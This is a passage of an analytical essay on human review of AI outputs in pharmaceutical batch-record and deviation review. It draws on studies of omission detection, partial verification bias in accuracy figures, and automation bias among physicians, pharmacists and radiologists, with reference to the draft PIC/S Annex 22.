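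*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) illustrates a similar imbalance with a maze. If software claims the maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can check the claim by following the line. But a drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. A flag on a batch record is like the drawn route, because a person can usually confirm or dismiss it by opening the page. Confirming a clean report is more like showing that the maze has no way out.

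A site might use a second AI system to check completeness, but experiments on other kinds of text suggest that this is unreliable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a clean note with one that had a single planted error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. The judges read the consultation transcript and assessed each note.

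The eight judge designs ranked notes with added or altered facts below their error-free versions 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with missing facts, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When the judges assessed single notes, as they would in practice, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. One design did better with a model from another family, but it still flagged only about a fifth of the notes with omissions.

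Earlier models had the same weakness. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing simple deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked three models from the older Qwen2.5 family to correct drafted lists. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but only 10% to 38% of the valid entries the researchers had removed. The model that found the most missing entries also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct.

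Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the software first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Both versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes, while the other detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

A batch record is easier to check for completeness in one respect, because the approved master record lists the steps, limits and signatures it must contain, so a reviewer doesn't have to take that list from the AI's report. Medical summaries have no such fixed list, and clinicians disagree about what belongs in them. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined suspected omissions in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. Reviewers of a deviation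 report might disagree as often about which circumstances it should have mentioned.

People may not share the AI judges' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but caught only a quarter to a third of each.

### Deviation classes, rejected vials and drafted specifications

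In the earlier cold-room example, checking the model's "minor" classification against the operator's report confirms only that the door stood open for 25 minutes. To verify the classification, the reviewer must check the temperature log for how long the room exceeded its limit, find out which products were inside, and apply the site's criteria for each class. The reviewer must also consider what evidence the model never received.

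When a vision system rejects a vial, an inspector can take the vial from the reject bin and look at it. A speck in the image may be an air bubble, which will rise when the inspector turns the vial, or a glass fragment. A bubble means the site has lost one good unit, whereas glass may point to damage on the filling line and more fragments in vials that the system accepted.

Examining the vials an AI rejects doesn't verify the ones it accepts, so a person must also inspect some of those. The camera's surroundings can also affect the results. The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 gives deteriorating or altered lighting as an example of what regular monitoring should detect.

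The reviewer of a drafted specification compares each limit with the data and the registered specification, but must also check for omissions. They list what the regulations, the pharmacopoeia (the official book of drug standards) and the marketing authorisation require, then look for each item in the draft. For example, a draft for a non-sterile liquid might have correct limits for strength and acidity but no microbiological limit, a gap the reviewer would find only by starting from the requirements. Some requirements are specialised, such as the contaminant limit test that the FDA mentioned to Purolea as part of identity testing for one high-risk ingredient.

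### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the original records, competence in the process, enough time, and the authority to disagree with the AI.

Original records matter because every summary leaves something out. Inspectors at the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, warned in *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) that people who review paper copies or exported reports of electronic data are unlikely to detect anomalies, even if the system is validated and secure. Operators who prepare these reports can influence which data appear in them and how. The inspectors were writing about people, but an AI summary also determines what the reviewer sees.

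Summaries written by experts are not a safe substitute either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as reference answers and found that every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation. Someone who checks an AI summary against another summary may therefore be using a flawed standard.

Fok argues that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one. In the hold-time example, the reviewer must know that the limit exists and which events start and stop the clock. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports further requirements from Piyush Modi of the drug company Amneal, who wants reviewers to understand the AI system, follow written procedures, and be able to show an inspector that trained staff used a validated tool. Reviewers still need to understand the process,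 because someone could know the software's error rate without knowing why a solution must not stand overnight.

Modi also expects AI to save time, letting teams identify trends in minutes or hours instead of working through hundreds or thousands of pages. But if a site uses AI to shorten its batch reviews, reviewers may no longer have time to redo the assessment. If reading a page takes two minutes, for example, reading 112 pages takes 3 hours and 44 minutes. A reviewer with 20 minutes would have less than 11 seconds per page.

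Individual reviewers must also be able to use the quality unit's authority to reject a batch. If agreeing with the software takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of justification and a supervisor's consent, reviewers have a reason to agree. Modi and his fellow panellist, Stephanie Wimberly, said that people must be held accountable when AI overlooks a critical problem. Holding reviewers accountable would be unfair if they had no practical way to overrule the system.

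### Whether explanations count as evidence

Many AI systems display an explanation with the result, such as a heat map over an image or a few sentences of reasoning. Fok argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The experiments that Fok compiled fit this claim, but Fok also decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

Highlighted text is enough to verify some AI conclusions but not others. In one of Fok's examples, software answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is enough to verify the answer. In another, software classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so the highlighted praise doesn't support the conclusion.

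A reviewer can confirm that an operator recorded a passing filter test by reading the highlighted entry in the batch record, but needs more than the highlighted words "door open 25 minutes" to confirm that the deviation was minor.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's result. If the model flags a vial as defective but the heat map highlights the edge of the label instead of the liquid, the inspector has reason to distrust the result. The vial could still be defective, so the inspector has to look at it anyway. A heat map centred on the liquid doesn't prove there is a defect, because the model may have mistaken a bubble for glass.

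Under the draft Annex 22, the system should record during testing which features contributed to a classification, using heat maps or similar techniques where applicable. Someone should review those features before the site approves the test results. This review provides evidence of whether the model generally relies on sensible features, but it does not replace examining a particular vial.

The reasons a language model gives may not describe how it reached its result. For a single decision, Fok considers this less important than whether the person can check the reasons. Suppose the AI in the hold-time example had written that the solution waited from 14:20 to 16:05, or 1 hour and 45 minutes, against a limit of 24 hours. A reviewer who opened the two pages would see that the dates differed and find the error, whether or not the software had made that calculation. The stated reason would have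 been useful, but the evidence would be the two entries in the record.

Rochia sets a more demanding standard, arguing that people must understand the AI's inputs and assumptions and reconstruct its reasoning, which most AI systems do not reveal. Such understanding matters when a company decides whether a tool is fit for use. But a reviewer checking an individual batch can establish that the hold time was too long without knowing how the software missed it.

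### A classifier at the wrong site

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Sachin Bhandari, a consultant at TrustBridge Compliance, describes an error that reviewers missed while approving outputs one at a time. A European client had built an AI tool to classify deviations. The tool processed a description of the incident, prompted the person reporting it to answer a few questions, and proposed a risk class and content for the corrective and preventive action. The quality team approved each classification.

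During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the classifications by site. The model had rated every deviation from one site medium or low. They found that it had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. According to Bhandari, the model gave deviations low or, at most, medium ratings when they lacked familiar words such as "sterile". Some of the deviations should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

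This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. Bhandari doesn't give the number of deviations or explain how the team established the correct classes. He concludes that some errors become visible only when people look at a few hundred outputs together, but he doesn't say whether the approvers examined any evidence beyond the incident descriptions. If they had redone each assessment from the records, they might have caught some of the high-risk cases individually.

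If many of the cases were borderline, even careful reviewers could find each medium rating defensible and miss that a long run of them with no high rating is suspicious. Suppose that 15% of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk. The chance of finding none among 40 independent deviations would be 0.85 to the power of 40, or about 0.15%. The run would still not prove that the model was wrong, because packaging might carry less risk than sterile manufacturing. Someone would have to examine the individual cases to find out.

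Several precautions in the draft Annex 22 could have exposed the mismatch earlier. The draft lists geographical site among the subgroups that a company might need to cover in its test data. It also calls for regular checks that the inputs still match the model's intended use. The packaging site's deviations would probably have failed those checks, even though each proposed class looked reasonable to the person approving it.

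## How does a review come to depend on what the AI reported?

The quality team in Bhandari's account approved every class that the deviation tool proposed, so people formally made each decision. But at many sites the class sets the size of the investigation. If the model rates a serious deviation as low, the site collects less evidence about it, and the approver has less reason to question the rating.

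Some companies write this kind of dependence into their procedures. At others, reviewers drift into it even though the procedure still requires a full check.

### Dependence written into a procedure

Review by exception, in which a person examines only the items a system has flagged, can be done without AI. Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz, in *Case Study 7 Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records*, describe electronic systems that collect data from manufacturing equipment and in-process tests. To keep the batch record to a reasonable length, these systems report only exceptions and deviations. People normally don't review the rest, on the reasoning that a process running within its specifications needs no special review.

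In a conventional system, an exception comes from a written rule, such as one that triggers an alarm when a mixing tank leaves the range of 20 to 25 °C. A reviewer can read the list of rules and see what the system does not check. In the earlier hold-time example, the site could have checked whether any rule compared the end of mixing with the start of filtration. A model that learned from past records has no such list, so the site knows which errors the model missed in testing but not which ones it will miss later.

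In a hypothetical procedure, software reads the 1,500 entries in a batch record and queues 12 of them for a reviewer. Once the reviewer resolves those 12, the system unlocks the release form. Nobody has made a decision about the other 1,488 entries in this batch, because when the site approved the procedure, it decided that entries the software didn't queue would not need review in any future batch.

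A risk class assigned by AI can have a similar effect on investigations. Apprentice's *Quality Agent* groups the exceptions in a production run by risk and suggests which to close or escalate, based partly on historical trends. Quality staff can accept or reject each suggestion. The company advertises batch reviews that are up to 80% faster.

In the cold-room example, suppose the site's procedure requires the temperature log only for high-risk deviations. If such a tool rates the event as low-risk, nobody retrieves the log, and the approver has to rely on the operator's report alone.

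A site can also plan its review schedule around the AI's result. iFactory's *Electronic Batch Record Drafting and Auto Reconciliation AI for Pharma Plants* cites an industry target of cutting 150 pages to 3 through review by exception. TetraScience's *Review by Exception (RbE)* claims that automation can cut the review of some laboratory plates (trays that hold many samples) from two hours to 14 minutes. These are marketing figures from companies that sell software for this purpose, but managers may plan with them.

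A manager might allow 15 minutes to review a batch without flags and two hours for a batch with many. A reviewer who wants to read an unflagged batch record in full has to ask for more time and explain why. The written procedure may still require a full review, and an inspector who reads it would not learn about the time limits.

### Dependence that grows through habit

Some reviewers stop searching once they have resolved the items the AI flagged. Suppose a procedure tells them to read the whole batch record and treat the AI's list as an aid. A reviewer starts with the list because it is the quickest way to begin. The list shows missing initials on page 12, a corrected weight on page 58 and a damaged label on page 90. When the reviewer has resolved all three, the screen shows no open items. The reviewer stops there and never reads page 74, where the yield calculation contains an error that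 the AI did not flag.

A long list of flags can shorten a reviewer's search of the remaining pages as much as an empty list can, because checking the flags uses up the available time and leaves the reviewer feeling that they have worked thoroughly. Experiments on reviewers would be needed to establish how often this happens.

A summary can influence a review even when the reviewer opens the evidence. In iFactory's product, a language model drafts the narrative sections of the batch record from equipment data, laboratory results, manual entries and deviations. A quality reviewer then reads, edits and signs the text. If a draft mentioned "a brief pressure fluctuation" during filtration, the reviewer might open the pressure chart, see a dip, assume it was the fluctuation and move on. A reviewer who started from the chart would have to work out what the dip was, and might find that the pressure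 had stayed below the limit for nine minutes.

This reviewer looked at the raw data in its original form, as the MHRA inspectors require. But the reviewer already had an interpretation from the summary, and only checked whether the chart was compatible with it.

Changes in reviewers' habits are harder to detect than changes in written procedures. Under the draft PIC/S Annex 22, a site should document any change to the process in which it uses a model and evaluate whether the model needs to be tested again. Rewriting a procedure from "read all pages" to "read flagged pages" is such a change. If reviewers gradually start reading only flagged pages, the process changes just as much, but nobody files a change request. The audit trail might show this most clearly, for example if reviewers opened 110 pages of a typical clean record in January and 9 in June.

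### Why checking only the flags makes the AI look perfect

Contingent review also distorts the figures a site uses to judge its AI. Medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests. They evaluate a new test by comparing its results with those of a more definitive test, the reference standard. Because the reference standard may be costly or invasive, doctors tend to give it mainly to patients who test positive on the new test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes the resulting error in the accuracy figures as partial verification bias.

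In a GMP review, the AI is like the new test, and a person's examination of the evidence is like the reference standard. An item the AI clears is like a patient who tests negative.

Suppose a site's AI checks 10,000 entries, of which 100 contain a real error. It flags 80 of the errors and mistakenly flags 120 correct entries.

| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
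| Cleared | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The site's reviewers check only the 200 flagged entries, confirming 80 errors and dismissing 120 false alarms. They don't check the 9,800 cleared entries, so they find none of the 20 errors the AI missed. The site therefore calculates the AI's sensitivity as 80 out of 80, or 100%, when the true sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

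The calculation doesn't measure how many errors the AI detects, because it would give 100% for almost any AI. If the software had found only 5 of the 100 errors, reviewers would have confirmed those 5 and found no missed errors, and 5 divided by 5 is also 100%.

A site can still measure false alarms accurately from the same review, even if it doesn't know how many errors the AI missed. Reviewers confirmed 80 of 200 flags as real errors, and this 40% rate is correct because people checked every flag. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that such predictive values remain unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the reference standard.

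Checking a few cleared items does not remove the bias if the site then pools all the checked items. Arifin and Yusof use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had angiography, the invasive reference test, and 427 of those 471 had a positive scan. Angiography confirmed disease in 195 patients with positive scans and 5 with negative ones, which gives an uncorrected sensitivity of 97.5% (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 99.7%). This narrow interval is misleading because it reflects only chance variation among the patients who had angiography and does not account for the other 2,217.

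Researchers have often failed to notice verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%.

### Estimating the missed errors from a random sample

Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for this bias in 1983. Applied to the example, it requires people to check a random sample of cleared entries and scale up what they find:

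- Estimated missed errors = errors found in the sample ÷ entries in the sample × all cleared entries
- Estimated sensitivity = confirmed flags ÷ (confirmed flags + estimated missed errors)

Suppose the reviewers check 500 of the 9,800 cleared entries and find one error. At that rate, the AI missed about 19.6 errors across all the cleared entries. Its estimated sensitivity is the 80 errors it caught divided by 99.6 total errors, or about 80%. If the site had pooled all the checked entries without scaling up the sample, it would have calculated 80 divided by 81, or 98.8%.

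*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to algorithms that search patient records. In its basic design, people review every record the algorithm flags and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each sampled record represents a fixed number of unflagged records, which would be 19.6 in the GMP example.

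The correction depends on how the site chooses its sample. Begg and Greenes assumed that, among items with the same test result, people check a random subset. A reviewer who skips pages with poor handwriting would break this assumption if those pages contain more errors, and the estimate of missed errors would be too low. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test the assumption because the data they would need are missing. But a site can satisfy it in advance by having a computer draw entries at random and requiring reviewers to check every entry drawn.

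Tang and colleagues also assume that the human check is always right, which is doubtful for batch records. If reviewers notice only half of the errors in the cleared entries they sample, the site would on average estimate 10 missed errors instead of 20, and the AI's sensitivity would appear to be about 89%.

*One note in three* (2026), a preprint on AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, so the difference doesn't directly measure what the clinicians missed. But if even part of the difference comes from errors they missed, a random sample checked by people would make an AI look more sensitive than it is.

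A site must also examine flagged and cleared items to the same standard. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients extend the arm. The researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the others after 7 to 10 days. But 181 patients with negative results also had X-rays, which made a correction possible. Measured against X-rays alone, the share of negative results that were right was lower than the researchers had reported, and below the 97% they wanted.

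Drug manufacturers could make the same mistake if they checked the original records for batches the AI flagged, but counted the batches it cleared as correct when no customer complained. Many errors in a batch record never lead to a complaint, and a patient who receives a weak dose may not realize that the medicine was at fault.

### How little one observed error tells a site

The example's estimate of 80% is almost exactly right, but partly by luck. Finding one error in a sample of 500 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 1 to 106 missed errors, so the AI's sensitivity could be as low as 43% or as high as 99%. The approximate formula from Tang and colleagues gives a similar range, 38% to 96%.

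If the site could repeat its random check many times on the same 9,800 entries, with the same 20 errors among them, it would get different answers:

| Errors found in 500 cleared entries | Chance of this result | Estimated missed errors | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 19.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 39.2 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58.8 or more | 58% or less |

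In about one check out of three, the site would find no errors and again estimate a sensitivity of 100%. Tang and colleagues give a method for setting an upper limit on the number of missed errors in this case. The limit is the largest number of missed errors that would still produce a clean sample at least 2.5% of the time. Here that number is 70, so the sensitivity could be as low as 53% even after a clean sample.

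Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warn against relying on the correction for this bias when researchers find few missed cases. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the reference examination. The study found no missed cases, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

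Corrected sensitivity was much more stable in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the reported 65% would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40. The stability depended on how many missed cases the researchers found. A good AI misses few cases, so a site needs much larger samples than intuition suggests, or another method, such as planting errors.

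A random sample with a wide interval is still better than checking only the flags, because a site that reports "80%, possibly as low as 43%" knows it needs more evidence. Checking only the flags can produce a figure of 100%, which gives the site no reason to look further.

### How biased figures lead to less checking

A site that sees 100% sensitivity for several quarters may reasonably conclude that it can reduce its checks of cleared entries. With fewer checks, reviewers find even fewer missed errors, and the next report further supports the reduction.

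Reviewers' own experience may also discourage them from reading what the AI cleared. In the example, a reviewer who opens 50 cleared entries at random has about a 90% chance of finding no error. After a few such attempts, reading cleared pages seems like a waste of time. Nearly all the cleared entries are correct, but they still contain one in five of the errors.

The same figures can also hide a decline in the AI's performance. Suppose a new form layout causes the AI to find only 40 of every 100 errors instead of 80. Reviewers now confirm 40 errors and find none that the AI missed, so its apparent sensitivity stays at 100%. Managers see the number of confirmed errors fall by half and could mistake this for an improvement in manufacturing.

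The draft Annex 22 says that a site should regularly monitor a model's performance using its defined metrics, and lists sensitivity as one possible metric. The clause does not specify that people must check cleared items to calculate sensitivity, so a site could follow it and still report 100% every month. Monitoring the input data for changes, which a separate clause covers, might detect the new form layout, but not an error type that the AI has always missed.

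Retraining can build the bias into the next version of the model. To train a new version on accumulated records and test it before use, a site needs labels that mark each entry as right or wrong. Reviewers have labelled the 200 flagged entries. If the site labels the other 9,800 as correct because nobody reported a problem, it trains the new version to treat the 20 missed errors as normal entries.

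Using only the 200 reviewed entries would avoid those false labels. The new version could learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it would have no examples of the errors the old one missed.

Labels selected by the AI are even more harmful when a site uses them to compare models. Suppose a competing model detects all 100 errors and raises the same 120 false alarms as the old one. The site's labels contain only 80 errors, so the test counts the other 20 detections as false alarms. Both models appear to have 100% sensitivity, but the old model appears to raise 120 false alarms and the better model 140, so the site would keep the old model.

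This sequence is deduced from how sites would calculate the figures, not from observations at a named manufacturer. Draft Annex 22 addresses part of it by calling for a very high degree of correctness in test labels and advising against generating them with tools such as generative AI. A "correct" label that rests only on the AI's clearance would hardly meet that standard. But these clauses apply to test data, and the draft sets no similar standard for training labels.

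## How much does seeing the AI's answer change what people find?

A reviewer who has seen an AI report that lists no problems may search less than one who hasn't. Researchers can measure this by giving people similar cases with a correct AI output, a wrong one or none. No published trial appears to have done so with reviewers of batch records, so the best evidence comes from studies of pharmacists, physicians and radiologists. In most of these studies, correct output improved people's performance and wrong output worsened it, although the size of the harm varied widely. Few distinguish between people who followed a false AI statement and people who overlooked a problem the AI hadn't reported.

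### Physicians given faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

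The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

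Participants could choose whether to use the model, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did compare decisions made with and without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support reduced their accuracy significantly below what they achieved alone, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

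*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. But when one of these physicians was right unaided and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

Citations made the physicians more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, and resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. The study sorted the model's answers by citation support, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a page reference in an AI report could have the same effect on a quality reviewer who doesn't open the page.

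### People who check drafts and filled prescriptions

Quality reviewers check finished documents more often than they diagnose cases, so the experiment by Biro and others on AI-drafted replies to patients resembles their work more closely. In it, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts before "sending" them, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edit, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it. The experiment did not include physicians who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have made without the drafts.

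Reviewers of medical notes have done much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, which probably makes it easier to catch than a fluent false statement. The paper also reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

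*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the closest published task to GMP inspection. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without. The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw the probability the model assigned to each possible drug.

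Overall, the pharmacists made the correct decision 91.3% of the time without AI, 94.2% with the simple display and 93.1% with the probabilities. AI helped most when it correctly identified a wrong drug. Pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs on their own, but 91.8% with the simple display and 96.1% with the probabilities.

### Missed errors and false alarms

When the AI raises a false alarm, the reviewer has something to examine, but nothing alerts the reviewer to an error the AI misses. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about AI-drafted legal documents, where nothing in the draft shows that the software left out a controlling case.

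This is an argument about drafts, not an experimental result. People who know a subject well notice some gaps, as the physicians in the Biro experiment did, but those physicians missed most of them.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the system had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had marked as suspicious.

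The table compares their results with the pharmacists'. The percentages are the share of correct decisions, and the mammogram figures are medians across readers.

| Case and wrong AI output | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Wrong drug that the AI approved, simple display | 81.2% | 76.7% |
| Wrong drug that the AI approved, with probabilities | 81.2% | 83.3% |
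| Normal mammogram that the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Correct drug that the AI rejected, simple display | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| Correct drug that the AI rejected, with probabilities | 94.6% | 86.2% |

In the first row, the typical reader went from finding about ten of the 14 cancers to finding five or six. The same people had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so detecting them did not require software.

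Eye-tracking showed that readers with AI support fixed their gaze on the images of the missed cancers 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6% that seems too small to fully explain why they found so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also typically spent longer on cases with more AI marks, with 25 seconds on cases with no visible marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

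The drop of 32 points is large enough to take seriously, but it is a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the cases twice without AI, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. The sample was also small, and 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, a far higher share than in screening.

The pharmacists' results on errors the AI missed are much less certain than they look in the table, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI had approved. With 15 pharmacists per group, the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is only two decisions (23 correct out of 30 versus 25). The comparison with unaided work is also imperfect because the researchers used different images for it. A large effect of the AI's missed errors can't be confirmed or ruled out from this experiment.

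The two studies had opposite results on false alarms. The pharmacists wrongly rejected more correct drugs when the AI recommended rejecting them, based on 240 decisions in each group. The mammography readers did better on cases where the AI raised a false alarm than they had on the same cases without AI. Most of the readers had already found these mammograms suspicious without AI. In one published example, the AI gave its marks scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, and such low scores may have reassured the readers.

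Reassurance from an AI can also change how sure people feel, even when they have examined nothing new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some kept their classification and changed only their confidence. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A clean AI report could likewise make a quality reviewer more confident in a batch, even if the reviewer has not examined another page.

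One study found that people were more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from AI than if it came from a person. The arrangement with AI was still less accurate overall than the one with two people (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

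### An earlier study with larger effects

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had found an even larger effect in 2023, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

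Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from real software, although the readers believed they did. The experiment measured whether readers agreed with a wrong rating that they could see and dispute, not whether they missed something the system had left unmarked.

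Taib and colleagues later used a commercial product and included cancers it had actually missed. They found a smaller drop than the 2023 study did, though the two results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. Still, the later study makes it harder to dismiss the 2023 result as an effect of using invented advice.

### Where AI help improved detection

In other trials, AI improved results on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and found that they were better at telling which women had cancer when they used AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists also spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the flags are right,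 but a cancer the AI didn't flag gets less attention.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. AI help improved their diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

Reviewers can make these gains overall and still find far fewer of the errors in items the AI clears. Suppose a set of records contains 100 errors, and reviewers without AI find 71. An AI system flags 80 of the errors, and reviewers confirm 95% of those, or 76. They find 39% of the 20 that the AI missed, or about 8, for a total of 84. If they had searched the cleared items as well as they do without AI, they would have found about 14 of those 20, for a total of 90.

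In this example, the AI raises detection from 71 errors to 84, but the reviewers' reliance on it costs about six errors that they could have found. With a weaker system that flagged only 50 errors, they would find about 67 in total, fewer than without AI. (The 71% and 39% come from the mammography study, and the other figures are invented.)

A study that reports only average accuracy can't show this loss. This also limits the best-known summary of the field, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?* But the combination did significantly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, according to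 MIT Sloan. Combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

Later trials of language models have mostly fitted this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. In their 2025 trial, physicians scored higher on patient-care tasks with the model but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

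Under GMP, a company can't replace its quality unit with software, so the comparison with AI alone is less useful than knowing how many errors people still find after the AI misses them. Most of these studies did not report that number.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. One likely reason is that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop searching sooner. They may also become more willing to dismiss an unclear sign as harmless.

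Errors are rarer among the items an AI check clears than in the full set. In the earlier example of 10,000 entries, one in 100 contains an error. Among the entries the AI cleared, only one in 490 does, compared with two in five of those it flagged. A reviewer who moves from the flagged entries to the cleared ones goes from finding errors often to finding almost none.

In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, noted that if about 0.4% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, using AI to rule out half of the people screened raises the rate among the rest to only 0.8%. He wondered whether readers would behave as if the rate were much higher, since they miss cases more often as prevalence falls.

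*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites earlier work by Kunar and others on software that highlights suspicious areas. The software reduced the prevalence effect when it was accurate, but people missed more cancers when it was inaccurate. In the paper's own experiments, intrinsic motivation reduced the effect, as did false but plausible feedback about people's error rates. A drug manufacturer could hardly give its reviewers false feedback, and it could give them true figures only if it knew how many errors they had missed.

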